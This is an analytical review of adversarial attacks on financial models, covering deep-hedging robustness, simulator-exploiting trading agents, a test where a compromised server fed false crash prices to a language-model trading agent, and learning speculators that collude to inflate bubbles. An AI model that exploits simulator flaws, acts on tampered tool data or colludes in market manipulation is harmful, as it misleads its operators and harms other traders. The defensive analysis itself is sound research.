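A bank that sells a call option receives a premium and must pay the buyer if the share price ends above an agreed level. To limit its risk, the bank buys some of the shares. If a $1 rise in the share price adds 50 cents to the value of the option, half a share per option cancels the exposure. The right holding changes with the price, so the bank keeps trading until the option expires. Its final profit is:

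premium + Σ hₜ · (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − payoff

where S is the share price and h the number of shares held. In deep hedging, a neural network chooses h at each date. Training runs the network on many simulated price paths and adjusts its weights to reduce a measure of risk.

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, attacked such networks and then trained them against the attack. They used two standard share-price models. Volatility is constant in the Black-Scholes model. In the Heston model, it varies randomly, so the network reads the current variance as well as the price and can also trade a contract whose value depends on future variance.

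The Heston networks minimised conditional value at risk, the average loss in a set fraction of the worst outcomes. The Black-Scholes networks minimised the entropic risk measure, which gives exponentially more weight to larger losses.

He and colleagues set the premium to zero because it does not affect which hedge is best. A loss of 1.93 therefore means that the bank would need to sell the option for 1.93 to bring its measured risk to zero. That would be a plausible price for a one-month option on a $100 share. If the share price is $100, a budget of 0.1 is about 0.1% of it.

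### Attacking a distribution of paths

The usual attack on a single path can move each price by at most δ, and the same limit applies to every path. An attack on the distribution instead limits the average movement across all N paths:

((1/N) Σ dₙᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ δ

Here dₙ is the largest change the attacker makes to any price on path n, and p determines how heavily the average counts large changes. With p = 2, four paths and a budget of 0.1, the attacker can move every path by 0.1, or move one path by 0.2 and leave the other three unchanged. As p grows, the formula approaches the single-path limit. The altered set of paths is always within a Wasserstein distance of δ from the original set, because moving each path to its altered version is one way to turn the original distribution into the altered one.

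The attacker can raise the average loss more by using more of the budget on paths where the loss is more sensitive. Suppose there are two paths, and each 0.1 of movement raises the loss by 0.3 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Moving both by 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.200. With the same budget and p = 2, the best attack moves the first by 0.134 and the second by 0.045, which raises the average loss by 0.224. Under conditional value at risk, paths outside the worst fraction do not affect the loss, so the first step of the attack leaves them unchanged.

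He and colleagues take 20 such steps, as in projected gradient descent. Their printed projection formula has a maximum where it should have a minimum, so it would leave an oversized perturbation unchanged. They also prove that, for small budgets, moving the existing paths is almost as harmful as the worst possible change to the distribution.

### Hedging losses under attack

The table gives losses in the Heston model for a network with ordinary training and one trained against a budget of 0.1.

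| Attack budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.93 | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.14 | 2.45 | 4.58 | 8.07 |
| Adversarial training | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 3.12 | 4.32 |

A budget of 0.1 raised the ordinary network's loss by 27%, and a budget of 0.5 quadrupled it. Adversarial training almost halved the loss at the largest budget but raised it by about 3% when there was no attack. The two rows come from separate tests, so differences of a few hundredths are unreliable.

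The attacks were also hard to see in the usual statistics. For budgets below 0.1, price autocorrelations changed by less than 0.005.

This is a white-box test on the trained network itself, so it is more convincing than one that reuses old perturbations. But He and colleagues used the same attack method in training and testing, and they acknowledge that stronger methods may exist. The attacker also sees each whole path before choosing how to change its beginning, which makes the test harsher than any attack in a live market.

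### Losses without an attack

He and colleagues also tested the networks on a million new paths from the same simulator, without an attack. They varied the number of training paths and chose the attack budget separately for each number. The adversary in the Heston columns could change both price and variance.

| Training paths | Heston, ordinary | Heston, adversarial | Black-Scholes, ordinary | Black-Scholes, adversarial |
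|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.21 | 2.86 | 2.414 | 2.411 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 2.398 | 2.395 |
| 20,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.386 | 2.386 |
| 50,000 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 2.380 | 2.380 |
| 100,000 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.377 | 2.377 |

With 5,000 paths, adversarial training more than halved the loss in the Heston model, but with 100,000 it made almost no difference. In the Black-Scholes model, it never reduced the loss by more than about 0.1%. This suggests that adversarial training mainly prevents overfitting here, because a network cannot rely on accidental details of a few paths if an adversary keeps changing them.

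Training on more simulated paths also prevents overfitting, and usually takes less computing time. Doubling the number of paths from 5,000 to 10,000 with ordinary training reduced the Heston loss to 3.00, almost as much as adversarial training did. Adversarial training on 100,000 Heston paths took about 10 hours, roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. Adversarial training is therefore most useful where a firm cannot easily produce more data.

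The budget that gave the best accuracy also fell as the amount of data increased. In the Heston model, it was 0.3 to 0.5 with 5,000 paths and 0.005 to 0.01 with 100,000. A firm with plenty of data that chose its budget for accuracy would train against attacks far smaller than 0.1, so it should not expect the protection shown in the previous table.

### Hedging real shares

The real-data test covered five US companies from March 2020 to September 2021. He et al. trained the networks on simulated paths based on earlier prices, then used them to hedge an option on the average price over 30 days. One training set used fixed simulator parameters, estimated from the 250 days before 8 March 2020. The other used parameters drawn at random from the range of estimates since 2008. The table gives the entropic loss for paths scaled to start at a price of 10.

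| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed parameters | 0.292 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.261 | 0.327 |
| Ordinary, varied parameters | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| Adversarial, fixed parameters | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| Adversarial, varied parameters | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.397 | 0.278 |

Adversarial training reduced the loss by 8% to 42% with fixed parameters, but increased it by 1% to 5% for all five companies with varied parameters. He and colleagues suggest that the old parameter ranges no longer matched the market and that adversarial training already provides enough protection against a wrong model.

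The simulated tests complicate this explanation. On new paths with varied parameters, ordinary training on 100,000 similarly varied paths beat adversarial training on paths with fixed parameters for four of the five companies, mostly by a wide margin. Training on random variation works well if the variation resembles later market changes, which it apparently did not in 2020. Adversarial training doesn't require guessing how the parameters will vary, but it does require setting a limit on how much the paths can be changed.

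The evidence from real prices is limited. The 300 test windows overlap so much that they contain only about a dozen separate 30-day periods, and all five shares went through the same market recovery. The test included no attacks on the networks, so it measures how well they performed in an unfamiliar market.

*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) addresses outdated data directly by constructing a training distribution that allows for market changes over time. Its adversary has two budgets, one for altering paths and one for making some paths more likely, as the adversary in the crash example does.

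### A generator controlled by economic indicators

In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their adversary less direct control. It changes economic indicators, such as interest rates, and a generator produces market data to match, so the adversary cannot choose prices itself.

The generator takes 46 indicators from a US Federal Reserve database, a stretch of earlier market data and a list of random numbers, and outputs the next stretch of data for several funds at once. An encoder compresses returns, daily price ranges and traded value into a shorter list of numbers. The generator produces new lists in this compressed form, a forecasting network makes them change realistically from day to day, and a decoder turns them back into market data. The generator trains against a discriminator in the usual way.

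The generator's loss also penalises errors in the mean and variance and rewards different outputs for different random numbers. These terms address the drift and mode collapse in Luszczynski's generator.

Xia and colleagues compared the generated prices with historical data. The autocorrelation of returns differed from the real one by 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the next best generator and 0.22 for TimeGAN, the design they built on. Correlations between funds were also closer to the real ones. But there is no historical data to check whether the generated prices remain realistic when the adversary creates combinations of indicators that have never occurred.

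### The adversary and the agent's beliefs

The adversary adds a limited change to the published indicators:

true indicators = published indicators + ε · change

Xia and colleagues justify this by noting that official statistics appear slowly, so the economy may have changed since the last release. The adversary learns by trial and error which changes reduce the trading agent's profit most.

Each day, the agent bets on a rise, bets on a fall or stays out of the market. It does not see the true indicators, so in the mathematical description it holds a probability distribution over them and updates it by Bayes' rule. The software uses a recurrent network to approximate this "belief" with several quantiles. For example, the network might output a 10% chance of a return below −2%, a 50% chance of one below 0.1% and a 90% chance of one below 1.5%. Unlike a normal curve, quantiles can describe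 a lopsided distribution like this one.

Xia and colleagues train the agent by comparing these quantiles with a five-day moving average, because training often failed to converge with an unsuitable target. The agent's belief is therefore closer to a range for recent returns than to an estimate of hidden inflation or interest rates. The agent can still use it to detect that the market has changed, but not to identify the cause.

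In each training step, the adversary first changes the indicators. The generator then produces the next market data, the agent updates its belief and chooses a position, and the resulting profit or loss helps train both players. Each player trains against the other's average past behaviour and not just its latest strategy, a method called fictitious self-play. Without the averaging, the agent might learn to bet on falling prices because the adversary had just caused several crashes. The adversary would then switch to causing rallies, and the two could keep countering each other's latest strategy indefinitely.

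### Returns on nine funds

Xia and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of nine exchange-traded funds. They used data from before 2018 for training, 2018 to 2020 for choosing settings and 2021 to 2024 for testing. The table compares the full method with holding the fund throughout and with a standard reinforcement-learning agent (DQN). The drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. All figures are percentages.

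| Fund | Annual return, holding | Annual return, DQN | Annual return, full method | Drawdown, holding | Drawdown, DQN | Drawdown, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial metals (DBB) | 0.0 | 13.6 | 26.0 | 35.1 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| Gold (GLD) | 4.8 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Natural gas (UNG) | −18.7 | 18.6 | 29.1 | 86.6 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| S&P 500 (SPY) | 7.7 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
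| Nasdaq-100 (QQQ) | 7.9 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 35.6 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Smaller US companies (IWM) | −3.3 | 10.7 | 17.3 | 33.1 | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Commodities (DBC) | 11.8 | 11.8 | 15.3 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 16.5 |
| Japanese yen (FXY) | −9.2 | 8.2 | 15.1 | 31.8 | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| British pound (FXB) | −3.1 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 12.8 | 7.6 |

The full method had the highest return on seven funds and the smallest drawdown on five, compared with all nine baselines and its own reduced versions. On gold, an agent with the same belief network and self-play as the full method, but no adversary or generator, earned slightly more, at 9.25%. On commodities, that agent earned 15.7% when trained with added random noise.

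Xia and colleagues also removed parts of the method. Averaged over the nine funds, the published figures come to:

| Version | Annual return | Drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.5% | 17.8% | 1.44 |
| Random changes to indicators, no adversary | 12.0% | 23.3% | 1.16 |
| No generator, adversary alters the agent's inputs | 8.9% | 20.6% | 0.89 |
| No fictitious self-play | 9.1% | 25.2% | 0.98 |

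The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Every removal worsened the average results. Choosing harmful indicators instead of random ones added 4.5 percentage points a year, which is the clearest evidence that the adversary itself was useful.

The version without a generator is the closest to a defence against false data, because its adversary alters what the agent observes. This version traded cautiously and earned only 1.4% a year on gold and 0.1% on the pound. In the crash example, a strong adversary also pushes the trader towards small positions or none.

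*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents that continually offer to buy and sell. Its training environments include one with random market parameters and one in which an adversary chooses the price drift, liquidity and depth from the same ranges. Using the same ranges helps separate the effect of choosing bad conditions from the effect of just varying them.

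The statistical tests reported by Xia and colleagues overstate the certainty of their results. The tests treat the nine funds as independent, although three follow US share prices and several others follow commodities. One p-value also contradicts the published returns table. Xia and colleagues compare the drawdown of the full method with that of the version without a generator and report a p-value of 0.00195, which is possible only if the full method did better on all nine funds. On gold, however, the full method had a drawdown of 8.3%, against 2.8% for the version without a generator. The table's figures give a p-value of about 0.04.

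The abstract also says the method performs better in extreme events such as the COVID pandemic. But the March 2020 market crash happened during the period used to choose settings, so it was not part of the test. The supporting case study covers the metals fund from 2021 to 2024, including a volatile period in 2022.

Training took an average of 22.22 hours per fund, or 200 hours for all nine. That is manageable for an agent that trades once a day and makes each decision in less than three milliseconds. Training a separate agent for each of 500 stocks at the same speed would take about 15 months on one machine.

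### Hard markets and false data

The tests by Xia and colleagues measured profit on real, unaltered prices, so they provide evidence of resistance to changing markets but not to an attacker who knows the agent. The tests by He and colleagues did include an attacker with full knowledge of the networks, but that attacker changed the market for everyone. The bank traded at the altered prices and the option paid out according to them, whereas a false data feed would change neither the trading prices nor the payout.

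The difference could be large. A standard hedge for a one-month option on a $100 share with 20% annual volatility changes by roughly 0.07 shares for each $1 move in the price. If the feed were wrong by 10 cents, the bank would hold 0.007 shares too many or too few, and would gain or lose less than a cent on a typical daily move of $1. An attacker who could not predict the next move would cause errors in both directions, which would mostly cancel out.

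A neural network may react much more abruptly than a standard hedge. A proper test for such reactions would keep the true prices for trades and payoffs, alter only the network's inputs, and recompute the attack against the trained network. The equivalent test for a trading agent would alter the prices behind its inputs and count how many positions reversed. Neither study includes such a test, so a firm worried about false data cannot rely on their results as evidence of protection.

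### Strategies that exploit the simulator

Another risk of training on generated markets is that an agent can learn to profit from the generator's mistakes. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, using an order-book generator that reacts to a trader's orders.

The generator's output resembled a real market when it ran alone, but its reactions to orders were less realistic. Large buy orders waiting in the order book raised the price more than actual purchases did. The generator relied too heavily on a pattern it had learned, that an excess of waiting buy orders often comes before a price rise.

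Several simple strategies made money from such flaws. One kept equal buy and sell orders at a fixed distance from the best prices and earned steady profits, which would be unrealistic for such a crude strategy. Another kept a much larger buy order than sell order, which caused the generator to push the price up. The strategy bought shares during the rise and sold them at a profit. A third exploited the simulator's pricing of new orders relative to the current best price, which let one small order shift the prices of later orders.

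Coletta and colleagues then trained a reinforcement-learning agent that observed only its own holding and the gap between the best buying and selling prices. It learned a mixture of the first two strategies without being told to look for flaws. An agent like this could perform very well in the simulator but lose money in a real market.

They repaired the generator in three ways:

| Change to the generator's inputs | Equal buy and sell orders | Larger buy order | Realism |
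|---|---|---|---|
| More features | Lost money | About broke even | Similar or slightly better |
| Also removed the imbalance at the best prices | Small loss | Lost control of the price | Prices moved more than 20% from the opening |
| Measured the imbalance over a random number of price levels | Substantial loss | Substantial loss | Prices moved about 10% from the opening |

The third repair gave the best protection, but the repaired model still produced stronger price trends than the original simulator. Coletta and colleagues tested the repairs only with the strategies they had already found, so a new search against the repaired model might reveal new weaknesses. They propose training adversarial agents alongside the generator so that it learns to resist them, but they have not yet tried this.

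The generator that Xia and colleagues used does not react to the agent's trades, so the agent cannot push prices up and then sell. The agent could still learn false patterns. If the 0.04 difference in autocorrelation were a false correlation between one day's return and the next, a rule that bought after rises and sold after falls would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 in the generated market, before costs. The rule would earn nothing from that pattern on real prices. The test on later real prices is essential because profits that depend on the generator's flaws should disappear there.

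An adversary can also exploit a flawed generator by finding indicator values that make it produce impossible markets. The agent would then give up profit to protect itself against events that cannot happen. Coletta and colleagues recommend testing a strategy in several simulators with different features and using the worst result as a cautious estimate. Firms with records of their own trades can also check whether known strategies earn roughly the same profits in a simulator as they did in the real market.

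## From a changed forecast to a financial loss

An attack on a forecasting model causes a financial loss only if it changes a trade. Most attack experiments report only forecast errors, slopes or flipped predictions.

### From forecast to trade

If the software always buys the same amount, an attack changes the trade only when it moves the forecast across the threshold in the trading rule. Under the earlier rule of buying above 0.5%, raising a forecast from 0.6% to 3% changes nothing. Some firms buy more when the forecast is higher, and then any shift changes the order size.

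The order also has to pass the firm's risk limits. Trading software usually checks an order against the available cash, the largest position the firm allows and the latest market price. If the firm already holds the maximum position it allows in a stock, a false "up" forecast won't lead to a purchase.

The trade then has to do worse, after costs, than what the firm would have done without the attack. Costs include fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect of the order itself on the price. Putting these together:

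average loss per attacked forecast = a · b · V · (c + r)

Here a is the share of forecasts on which the attack changes the trade, b is the share of those orders that pass the limits, V is the order size, c is the cost as a fraction of V, and r is the average return the firm gives up by choosing wrongly. In the one-minute experiment, the fixed perturbation changed about 42% of predictions from "down" to "up". With a = 0.42, $1 million orders, costs of 0.1%, every order passing the limits (b = 1) and no return given up (r = 0), the average loss is 0.42 × $1,000 = $420 per attacked forecast.

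### A forced purchase of $1 million

Suppose a false forecast makes a firm buy $1 million of a share and hold it for 20 days. If the share's expected return over that time is zero and buying and selling it costs 0.1% in total, the firm loses $1,000 on average.

It would have great difficulty noticing. Daily returns on the stock that Luszczynski used to train the generator had a standard deviation of 1.63%. Over 20 independent days that grows to 1.63% × √20 = 7.3%, or about $73,000 on this position. To distinguish an average loss of $1,000 from zero with the usual 95% confidence, the firm would need about

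(1.96 × 73,000 / 1,000)² ≈ 20,000

independent trades. Making one such trade at a time would take about 1,600 years. Trading many shares at once shortens the wait, but less than proportionally, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

A firm with a second record of prices can calculate the $1,000 loss much faster by rerunning its forecaster on the genuine prices, counting the trades that differ and multiplying by the known cost of each. It does not have to wait for the loss to stand out from market noise.

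The loss is larger if the forecaster has skill. Suppose its forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with actual 20-day returns, a value in the range reported earlier for the Kronos model, and both are normally distributed. Following the forecast's direction then earns an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 7.3% = 0.29%, or $2,900, which leaves $1,900 after costs. An attack that reverses the trade turns this into an average loss of $3,900, so it costs the firm $5,800. If the forecaster had no skill, reversing its trades would cost nothing extra, because they would already be random and lose an average of $1,000 each in trading costs.

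So an attacker who doesn't know where prices are going can make the trader lose only the value of the forecast and what the unnecessary trades cost.

### False prices and moved prices

These figures apply to a false data feed, where the firm chooses bad trades but does not overpay. There are two exceptions. In some currency and derivatives accounts, the broker is also the other party to the trade, so a dishonest broker could fill the order at the false price. A firm that posts offers can also lose money by basing them on the false price. If the true price is $100 and the feed shows $98, the firm may offer shares at $98.10. The exchange would match them with higher bids first, but other traders could buy any remaining shares at $98.10.

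An attacker who places real orders can make the firm overpay on any exchange. If the attacker pushes the price up by 2% before the firm makes its $1 million purchase, and the price then falls back, the firm loses about $20,000 on top of its $1,000 in costs. The hedging networks lost money in a similar way.

The speed of the reversal determines how easy the loss is to detect. The table gives the number of independent trades needed to distinguish each average loss from zero.

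| What the attack does | Average loss | Ordinary spread of results | Trades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces a purchase with no expected return | $1,000 | $73,000 | 20,000 |
| Reverses a forecast with some skill | $3,900 | $73,000 | 1,300 |
| Pushes the price up 2%, which reverses within 20 days | $21,000 | $73,000 | 50 |
| Pushes the price up 2%, which reverses within a day and the firm sells | $21,000 | $16,000 | 3 |

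### Trading losses on Google shares

Unlike most researchers studying these attacks, Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) simulated the trades, in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*. They attacked a small convolutional network that read 30 days of changes in Google's share price and recommended buying or selling based on where the price was likely to be 14 days later. They trained it on prices from 2006 to 2014 and attacked it on later prices, with full access to its gradients.

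The main attack used the fast gradient sign method to alter each daily price change by up to $4.54, the average size of a daily change in the data. An alteration of that size is large enough to double an average day's movement, and 30 of them in the same direction would shift the final price by $136. At the full $4.54 limit, the network's loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72 and the simulated profit fell sharply. A second attack altered only the most influential day in each window, by up to $10.42, and reduced profit by about half as much.

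The size of the fall in dollars is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues put the losses at about $200,000, but Gallagher and colleagues show these profits in charts and give no such total in their text. Google shares cost roughly $500 to $1,100 in the test period, so an average 14-day movement was perhaps $30. If the simulation traded one share each day for three years and was wrong every time, it would have lost only about $23,000, so a loss of $200,000 would require about nine shares per trade. The survey by Zeng and colleagues also says the experiment used two kinds of network when it used one, so its $200,000 figure deserves some caution.

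The attack also benefited from hindsight, because it increased the network's error against the correct label, which depends on the price two weeks later.

The network forecast poorly even before the attack. Its loss was 4.95, while a model that always gives 50% for both "buy" and "sell" would have a loss of 0.69, assuming the loss is an average, as usual. A loss that high means the network was often very confident and wrong.

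Gallagher and colleagues state totals only for an attack on the training data. They ran an existing model on the training windows, found the 10% with the least profitable trades and swapped their "buy" and "sell" labels. A new network trained on these labels lost $915 in the simulation, while one trained on the correct labels earned $2,748. The attacked network's accuracy fell only slightly, so a firm that monitored only accuracy could miss the attack. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the attack concentrated on the few windows where a mistake was expensive.

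Each total comes from a single trained network, so part of the difference may be chance. The clean network in this test had a loss of 2.65, compared with 4.95 for the clean network in the main attack. Gallagher and colleagues attribute that gap to new random starting weights. The gap is almost as large as the one between the clean network and the poisoned network, which had a loss of 5.8.

### A crash that only one agent saw

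False prices can also make an agent built on a language model behave erratically. In one *TradeTrap* test, a compromised server reported to the agent that Microsoft shares had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple shares 60% to $100. The agent treated this as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the server reported prices of $520.54 and $258.45, close to their earlier levels, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it wrongly treated the Apple shares as still held and made no trades.

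The 14 shares cost $1,900 at the false prices, which implies that the agent had about $2,400 in cash. Before the false crash, the shares were worth about $4,800. A broker that checked the order against the account's cash at market prices would have rejected it or filled only part of it. If the agent had been able to buy all 14 shares at the earlier true prices and had sold them the next day at the reported prices, it would have gained about $110.

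The agent's own records would show a false profit of about $3,000 for the same two days. That could do more harm than the trades themselves, because an agent that relies on those records may place larger orders later. The confusion on the third day is harder to attribute to the attack alone, because the agent lost track of its own sale, which might also have happened with accurate prices.

### A market maker that follows the order book

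*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulates a market in which every trader's profit is visible. The market has 20 buyers, 20 sellers and one market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker raises its buying and selling prices when the order book contains more buy volume than sell volume, and lowers them when it contains less.

The attacker sees only the public order book. It trains a surrogate model, a logistic regression on the prices and sizes at 20 levels on each side of the book, which predicts with about 70% precision whether the market will rise or fall in the next round. The attacker then uses the fast gradient sign method to find the changes to the book that would most mislead the surrogate. Many of these changes are impossible, such as reducing the size of other people's orders. The attacker therefore ignores the price changes and replaces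 each size change with a one-unit order, buying if the sign is positive and selling if it is negative. It cancels its unfilled orders after every round.

Miot compared this attacker with one that chose between buying and selling at random. The table shows the market maker's profit over 200 rounds, from 5,000 simulations with each attacker. The last two rows express values as percentages of the first row.

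| Market | Mean | Median | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 177,000 | 54,000 | 39,000 | 199,000 |
| Random orders | 71% | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Optimised orders | 67% | 92% | 72% | 70% |

Most of the damage came from adding orders, not from optimising them. Optimised orders lowered the mean profit by about 58,000 and random ones by 51,000. The median profit fell by about 4,300 with optimised orders and 2,700 with random ones. Optimised orders consistently lowered the median more, so the effect of optimising is probably real, but it is small.

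It is also small given how easy this market maker is to mislead. The market maker's rule depends only on which side of the book is larger, so a single order can move both of its prices by 10% when the two sides are nearly equal. A market maker that adjusted its prices gradually would give an attacker less to exploit. The orders were also not especially discreet, since the attacker placed up to 40 of them in each round, or roughly 7% of the volume in an average book.

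The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, nearly as much as it made the market maker lose. The money went to the 40 investors, whose average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000, a combined improvement of about 80,000. Miot acknowledges that making the attacker profitable would take more work.

### When an attacker can profit

A simple example shows what Miot's attacker lacked. Suppose a share is priced at $100, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by 2 cents while every 100 sold lower it by 2 cents. An attacker buys 10,000 shares, which raises the price to $102, and pays an average of $101 per share. If nobody else responds, selling the shares moves the price back to $100 and brings in the same average of $101. The attacker breaks even before costs and loses about $2,000 after them, at 0.1% of the value of each purchase or sale.

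Now suppose that a forecasting model predicts that the rise will continue, and its owner buys 10,000 shares. The purchase raises the price to $104. The attacker sells at prices from $104 down to $102 and makes $2 a share, or $20,000 before costs and about $18,000 after them. The owner paid $103 a share on average and loses $30,000 when the price returns to $100.

The attacker's gain per share equals the amount by which the victim's own purchase moves the price. The attack therefore makes money only if that movement exceeds the attacker's costs, here 0.2% of the price. In this market, the victim has to buy about 1,000 shares, or $100,000 worth, to move the price that much. If the victim buys less, the attacker can't compensate by buying more, because its costs grow with its own purchases. The attack also fails if the victim doesn't respond. With these numbers, it has to succeed a little more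 than one time in ten to break even.

In real markets, doubling the size of an order usually less than doubles its effect on the price, and other traders may sell as the price rises, before the victim buys.

An attacker who uses a false data feed doesn't need to push the price. The attacker knows when the victim will buy, so they can buy first and sell to the victim at a higher price, a practice called front-running. The same condition still applies, because the profit comes from the victim's effect on the price.

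*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines this problem for language-model agents that act on invented news. The attacker can post messages but has no capital, brokerage account or fast connection to an exchange, and so cannot profit from the attack. A single forced trade was also too small to stand out from market noise. It left victims $30 better off on average after a positive message and $125 better off after a negative one.

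A repeated campaign made each agent place orders of about $16,000 in the direction the attacker chose. Wang and Saxena estimate that a better-equipped trader could make about $10 from each agent by front-running, so 1,000 agents reading the same message would yield about $10,000. They did not measure this profit but calculated it from an assumed price effect for thinly traded shares. It would be smaller for the large companies in their tests, and the estimate leaves out the front-runner's own trading costs.

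They also mention taking the other side of the agents' trades, which is a bet on the market and may not pay. Agents that the campaign pushed into buying started with $10,000 and ended the two months an average of $1,309 ahead of unattacked ones. Most of that average came from one of the six shares, but a trader who had sold to the agents and waited would have lost money on five of the six.

### Speculators who learn to exploit trend followers

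Attackers can profit from predictable buyers without computing a perturbation. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes research by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which simulated speculators learned to do this by trial and error. Each speculator is a reinforcement-learning program that estimates the profit from each action in each market situation and updates its estimates as it trades. In this version, it also plans ahead by predicting how its trades will change the market.

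The speculators know the asset's true value, and the market includes momentum traders who buy after prices rise. When the value goes up, the speculators buy more than the increase justifies. The price overshoots, the momentum traders buy, and the speculators sell to them before the price falls back to the true value. The speculators do this without exchanging messages.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains why such cooperation is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator does better by selling before the others. If one stops cooperating early, before much of a bubble exists, the others have little means of punishing it. The programs nevertheless settled on strategies that change behaviour after certain price movements, which was enough to keep them coordinated. They created bubbles when trend following was strong.

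Momentum traders collectively buy enough to carry the price further, which is the condition for profit in the $100 example. Miot's simulation lacked this collective buying because its market maker was a single trader with a crude rule. The three one-minute classifiers described earlier may mostly follow the latest trend. If many firms used models like them, such speculators could exploit those firms.

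These results may not carry over to real markets. Goldstein argues that they should, because a program, unlike a person in a laboratory, can't tell an experiment from the real thing. But even if the program behaves the same way, the market around it may not. Coletta and colleagues showed how readily a learning agent finds profits that exist only in a simulator, and the strength of trend following here is an assumption of the model. Real speculators would also face traders who recognise a bubble and bet against it with more money than the simulated traders have.

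### Evidence from real markets

There appears to be no public record of a real attack in which someone computed price changes to mislead a trained forecasting model. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim could lose $1,000 a trade for years without noticing, and a firm that did notice would have good reason to keep quiet. But the lack of a record also fits the arithmetic above, in which attackers have trouble making money.

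In the nearest documented case, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, traded against the automated system of Timber Hill, a US broker, between November 2007 and March 2008. According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, they had worked out how the system would react to certain trading patterns, which let them influence the prices of rarely traded shares. They learned the system's responses by trading with it, much as in a query-based attack, and used no gradients or false data.

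Their trades set off automatic alarms at the Oslo exchange several times, according to the judgment published by Norges domstoler, the Norwegian court service. The exchange's staff investigated, and the case passed to the financial regulator and then to the police. So surveillance caught the pattern, although the exchange was looking for suspicious trading in general and not for attacks on algorithms.

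A court convicted both men in 2010. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices* reports that their fines roughly equalled what they had made from the trades, which suggests that the method was profitable. Norway's Supreme Court later cleared them, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. Two expert witnesses had testified that such trading was common practice. The case shows that outsiders can learn and exploit a trading program's reactions, but it is a poor guide to how courts elsewhere would treat orders optimised to produce a false forecast and meant to be cancelled.

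Wang and Saxena describe how a false news report moved the whole market in April 2013. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. The hackers falsified a report rather than a price series, but the resulting fall in prices was real, and any trend-following model would have treated it as real.

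### Limits on positions, prices and trading

Firms can limit the damage even when they can't detect an attack, most directly with a position limit. If the firm in the first example could buy at most $100,000 of a share, the average cost of a forced purchase would fall from $1,000 to $100, and the loss from a 2% push would fall from about $20,000 to $2,000.

A position limit also reduces the attacker's incentive. In the $100 example, a victim that bought only $100,000 would barely move the price enough to cover the attacker's costs. Spreading a large order over several hours or days has a similar effect, because the attacker must hold shares for longer and bear more risk. But a smaller limit reduces the profit from good forecasts in the same proportion.

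A cap on the size of each position doesn't stop an attacker from making the firm open and close it repeatedly. If each round trip costs 0.1% of the amount traded, one unnecessary $1 million round trip per trading day costs about $250,000 a year. A limit on total daily trading would cap this cost.

Price-deviation checks reject an order if the price is too far from a reference. They work well against sudden changes. Comparing Apple's reported $100 with the previous day's price would have stopped the *TradeTrap* agent at once. Slow changes are harder to catch if the reference is a recent average, because the average follows the price. Suppose the reference is the mean of the previous ten one-minute prices and the limit is 1%. A price that climbs 2% in ten minutes ends about 1.1% above the reference, so the check blocks the order. If the climb takes 20 minutes, the gap is about 0.55% and the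 order goes through. The fixed perturbation in the one-minute experiment changed closing prices by at most 0.075%, far below any limit a firm could use without rejecting ordinary trades.

Miot's market already contained protections of this kind. A reference price could not move more than 10% in one round, and every trader had a stop-loss, a rule that ends its trading once its losses reach a set amount. The market maker still lost profit to the attacker, because limits this wide prevent very large losses but not smaller, steady ones.

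Trading halts have the same weakness. An exchange that pauses trading after a 5% move would not react to a 2% push. A firm can also set its own halt, such as after losing $50,000 in a day. On a $1 million position in the share from the first example, that loss is about three standard deviations, so ordinary movements would rarely trigger the halt. A loss of $1,000 per trade would never trigger it.

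Some safeguards give an attacker another target. A firm may sell automatically when a share falls 10% below the price the firm paid. If this rule uses the false feed, an attacker can trigger the sale by reporting a fall, without misleading the forecaster. An attacker can also use real orders to push the price down to that level, then buy the shares cheaply. An automatic halt can also keep a firm out of the market when it most needs to trade.

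All of these checks therefore need prices from a source that the forecaster doesn't use. An agent that checked its cash against a false Apple price of $100 would calculate that it could afford more than twice as many shares as it really could.
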